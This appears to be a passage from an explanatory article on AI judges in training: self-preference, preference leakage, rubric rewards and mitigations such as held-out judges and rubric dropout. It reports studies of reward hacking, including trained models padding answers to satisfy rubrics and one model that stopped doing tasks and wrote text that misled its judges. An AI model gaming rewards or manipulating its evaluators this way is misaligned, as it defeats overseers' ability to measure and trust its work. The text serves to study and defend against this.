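For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero. This could mean that neither model favours its own student, or that the two models have similar preferences and favour both students equally. The score only compares the two judges with each other, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

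| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The older judges' weakness may partly explain the last figure, since a judge that often chooses at random shows less favouritism of any kind.

Students seem to pick up the judge's preferences mainly from its writing. When they learned only from the large models' choices between pairs of answers, the bias score was just 5.2 per cent. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so asking them whether an answer looks familiar wouldn't reveal the bias.

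Judges don't always favour their own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge the answers. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate of 34 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from the other judges. GPT-4o gave itself 26 per cent, compared with 42 per cent from the others. The paper reports these as relative differences of roughly +90 and −38 per cent, but both gaps are 16 percentage points. Neither gap proves that a judge is biased, because the other nine judges could be wrong. All ten models are now old.

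### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use a rubric score directly as the reward in training. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of points earned:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge says that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. (Rubrics with penalties need a small adjustment.) The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

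With the refund rubric, answer A earns $8/8 = 1$ and answer B earns $2/8 = 0.25$, so training would produce more replies that, like A, leave out the deadline.

Developers can use a judge's rubric scores to train a model on tasks that have no answer key, but doing so trains the model to satisfy a particular rubric as a particular judge applies it.

### How a rare error becomes common

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

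$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

If a judge is biased toward some feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, a model trained on its verdicts can learn to add that feature. Noise doesn't have this effect because it varies from one verdict to the next.

Suppose 10 per cent of the shop's draft replies are sound, and the judge gives them 9 out of 10. Another 1 per cent cheerfully promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and the judge gives them 10, as the raters would have. The remaining 89 per cent are poor and get 5. The shop generates several drafts for each customer and sends the one with the highest score.

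| Drafts per customer | Sound reply sent | False promise sent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 59% | 10% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 71% | 26% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9.6 |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 10.0 |

With 100 drafts, the chance that at least one contains a false promise is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. The judge seriously misjudges only one draft in a hundred, but choosing the draft with the highest score tends to select that one. As the number of drafts grows, using the judge helps a great deal at first and then does harm, while the average score keeps rising.

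Training differs from choosing among drafts, but it also makes high-scoring answers more common, so it can have a similar effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that optimizing against a reward model can first improve answers and then make them worse.

### Rising rewards and falling quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. On the model's medical answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent.

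Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share of these credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Typically, a judge gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or accepted an answer that was on topic but never made the required claim.

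A judge's 83 per cent agreement rate with human labels is of little use in predicting that most of the later gains will be false, because it was measured on answers the model wrote before it was trained to raise the judge's score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade a model throughout its training, but used only GPT-4o-mini's grades as rewards. On hard medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell as the other rose, although Claude's errors might have changed as the answers did. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, so developers still train with cheaper judges.

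A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

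The researchers found that about 90 per cent of the points in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. It's much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. They describe this imbalance as only a plausible explanation, since they didn't change the rubrics and train again.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its answers against two sets of criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics similar to those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria kept out of training. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

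Before training, the researchers had also edited the model's answers to see what the reward paid for. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then kept the criteria but changed how the points added up:

| Training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Points for each criterion separately | 26.0 |
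| The same, with shorter answers | 27.1 |
| Points only when a whole group of criteria holds | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Awarding separate points seems to cause part of the loss, because a model can make up for missing the main decision by mentioning several minor things. But most of the loss remained when the researchers removed this incentive.

The results were less bad on multiple-choice exams, which don't need a judge. The model trained on medical rubrics fell from 65.2 to 62.6 per cent on a medical exam, while a version trained on science rubrics improved from 41.1 to 44.7 per cent on a difficult science exam. The medical training seems to have damaged the way the model answers patients much more than its medical knowledge.

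### Judges from other families

Changing the judge is the obvious remedy for self-preference and preference leakage. Dietz and colleagues suggest letting several models vote and leaving out any related to the system under evaluation. But developers often don't disclose which models' answers they trained on, so an evaluator may not know which judges are related. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

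Unrelated judges can still disagree badly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared a model's answers to science questions before and after training, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3 per cent. A developer who had used only one of these judges would have confidently concluded that training improved the answers or that it made them worse, depending on the judge.

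Averaging judges' ratings can cancel opposite biases but not shared ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the group's average. On 100 new prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

### Judges held out of training

A developer can keep one judge out of training and use its scores to decide when to stop training. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, stopping when Claude's score peaked would have avoided the later decline. But a developer who compares hundreds of versions by the held-out judge's score also selects for that judge's errors, though much less intensively than training does.

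In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and fitted smaller judges to its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first. Models trained with the score-only judges eventually earned high marks from those judges but falling marks from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with the reasoning judges earned high marks from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b.

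When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that one small model had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled the judge into approving of it. The same method also misled GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, the small model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might not have failed in the same way. The original agreement figures did not reveal the problem. The best score-only judges had agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as the reasoning judges did, with values near 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

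### Fresh labels and hidden criteria

The researchers who read those answers noticed what two strong judges had missed. Fresh human labels therefore defend well against tricks that fool only automated judges, provided that people label the *trained* model's answers. Fresh labels don't correct mistakes that people share with the judge, such as favouring the false promise of a refund.

Even when collecting fresh labels, raters can't reward something that no longer appears in the answers. The shop could mix in older replies and some written by its staff, so that raters sometimes see a deadline warning. It should also hide the judge's verdicts from raters, because those verdicts easily sway people. Where raters have to review the verdicts, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some false ones to check whether anybody objects.

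Developers can also hide criteria from training, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the physicians' list. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues propose, ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them for reward. With about half of the criteria dropped each time, Claude's score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The method slows the decline but can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions.

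Dietz and colleagues warn that hidden criteria stop being a safeguard if a model can guess them. They suggest asking a model to predict the hidden list, then checking how much the rankings change when its guesses replace the real criteria. A guessable criterion can still be good. Most people could guess that advice about chest pain should say when to call an ambulance, and saying so clearly improves an answer. The danger is greater when a criterion only requires an answer to mention something, because a model can then add the phrase without giving useful advice.

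The hidden list should also come from someone who has read the returns policy but not the approved replies, or it will probably leave out the deadline again.
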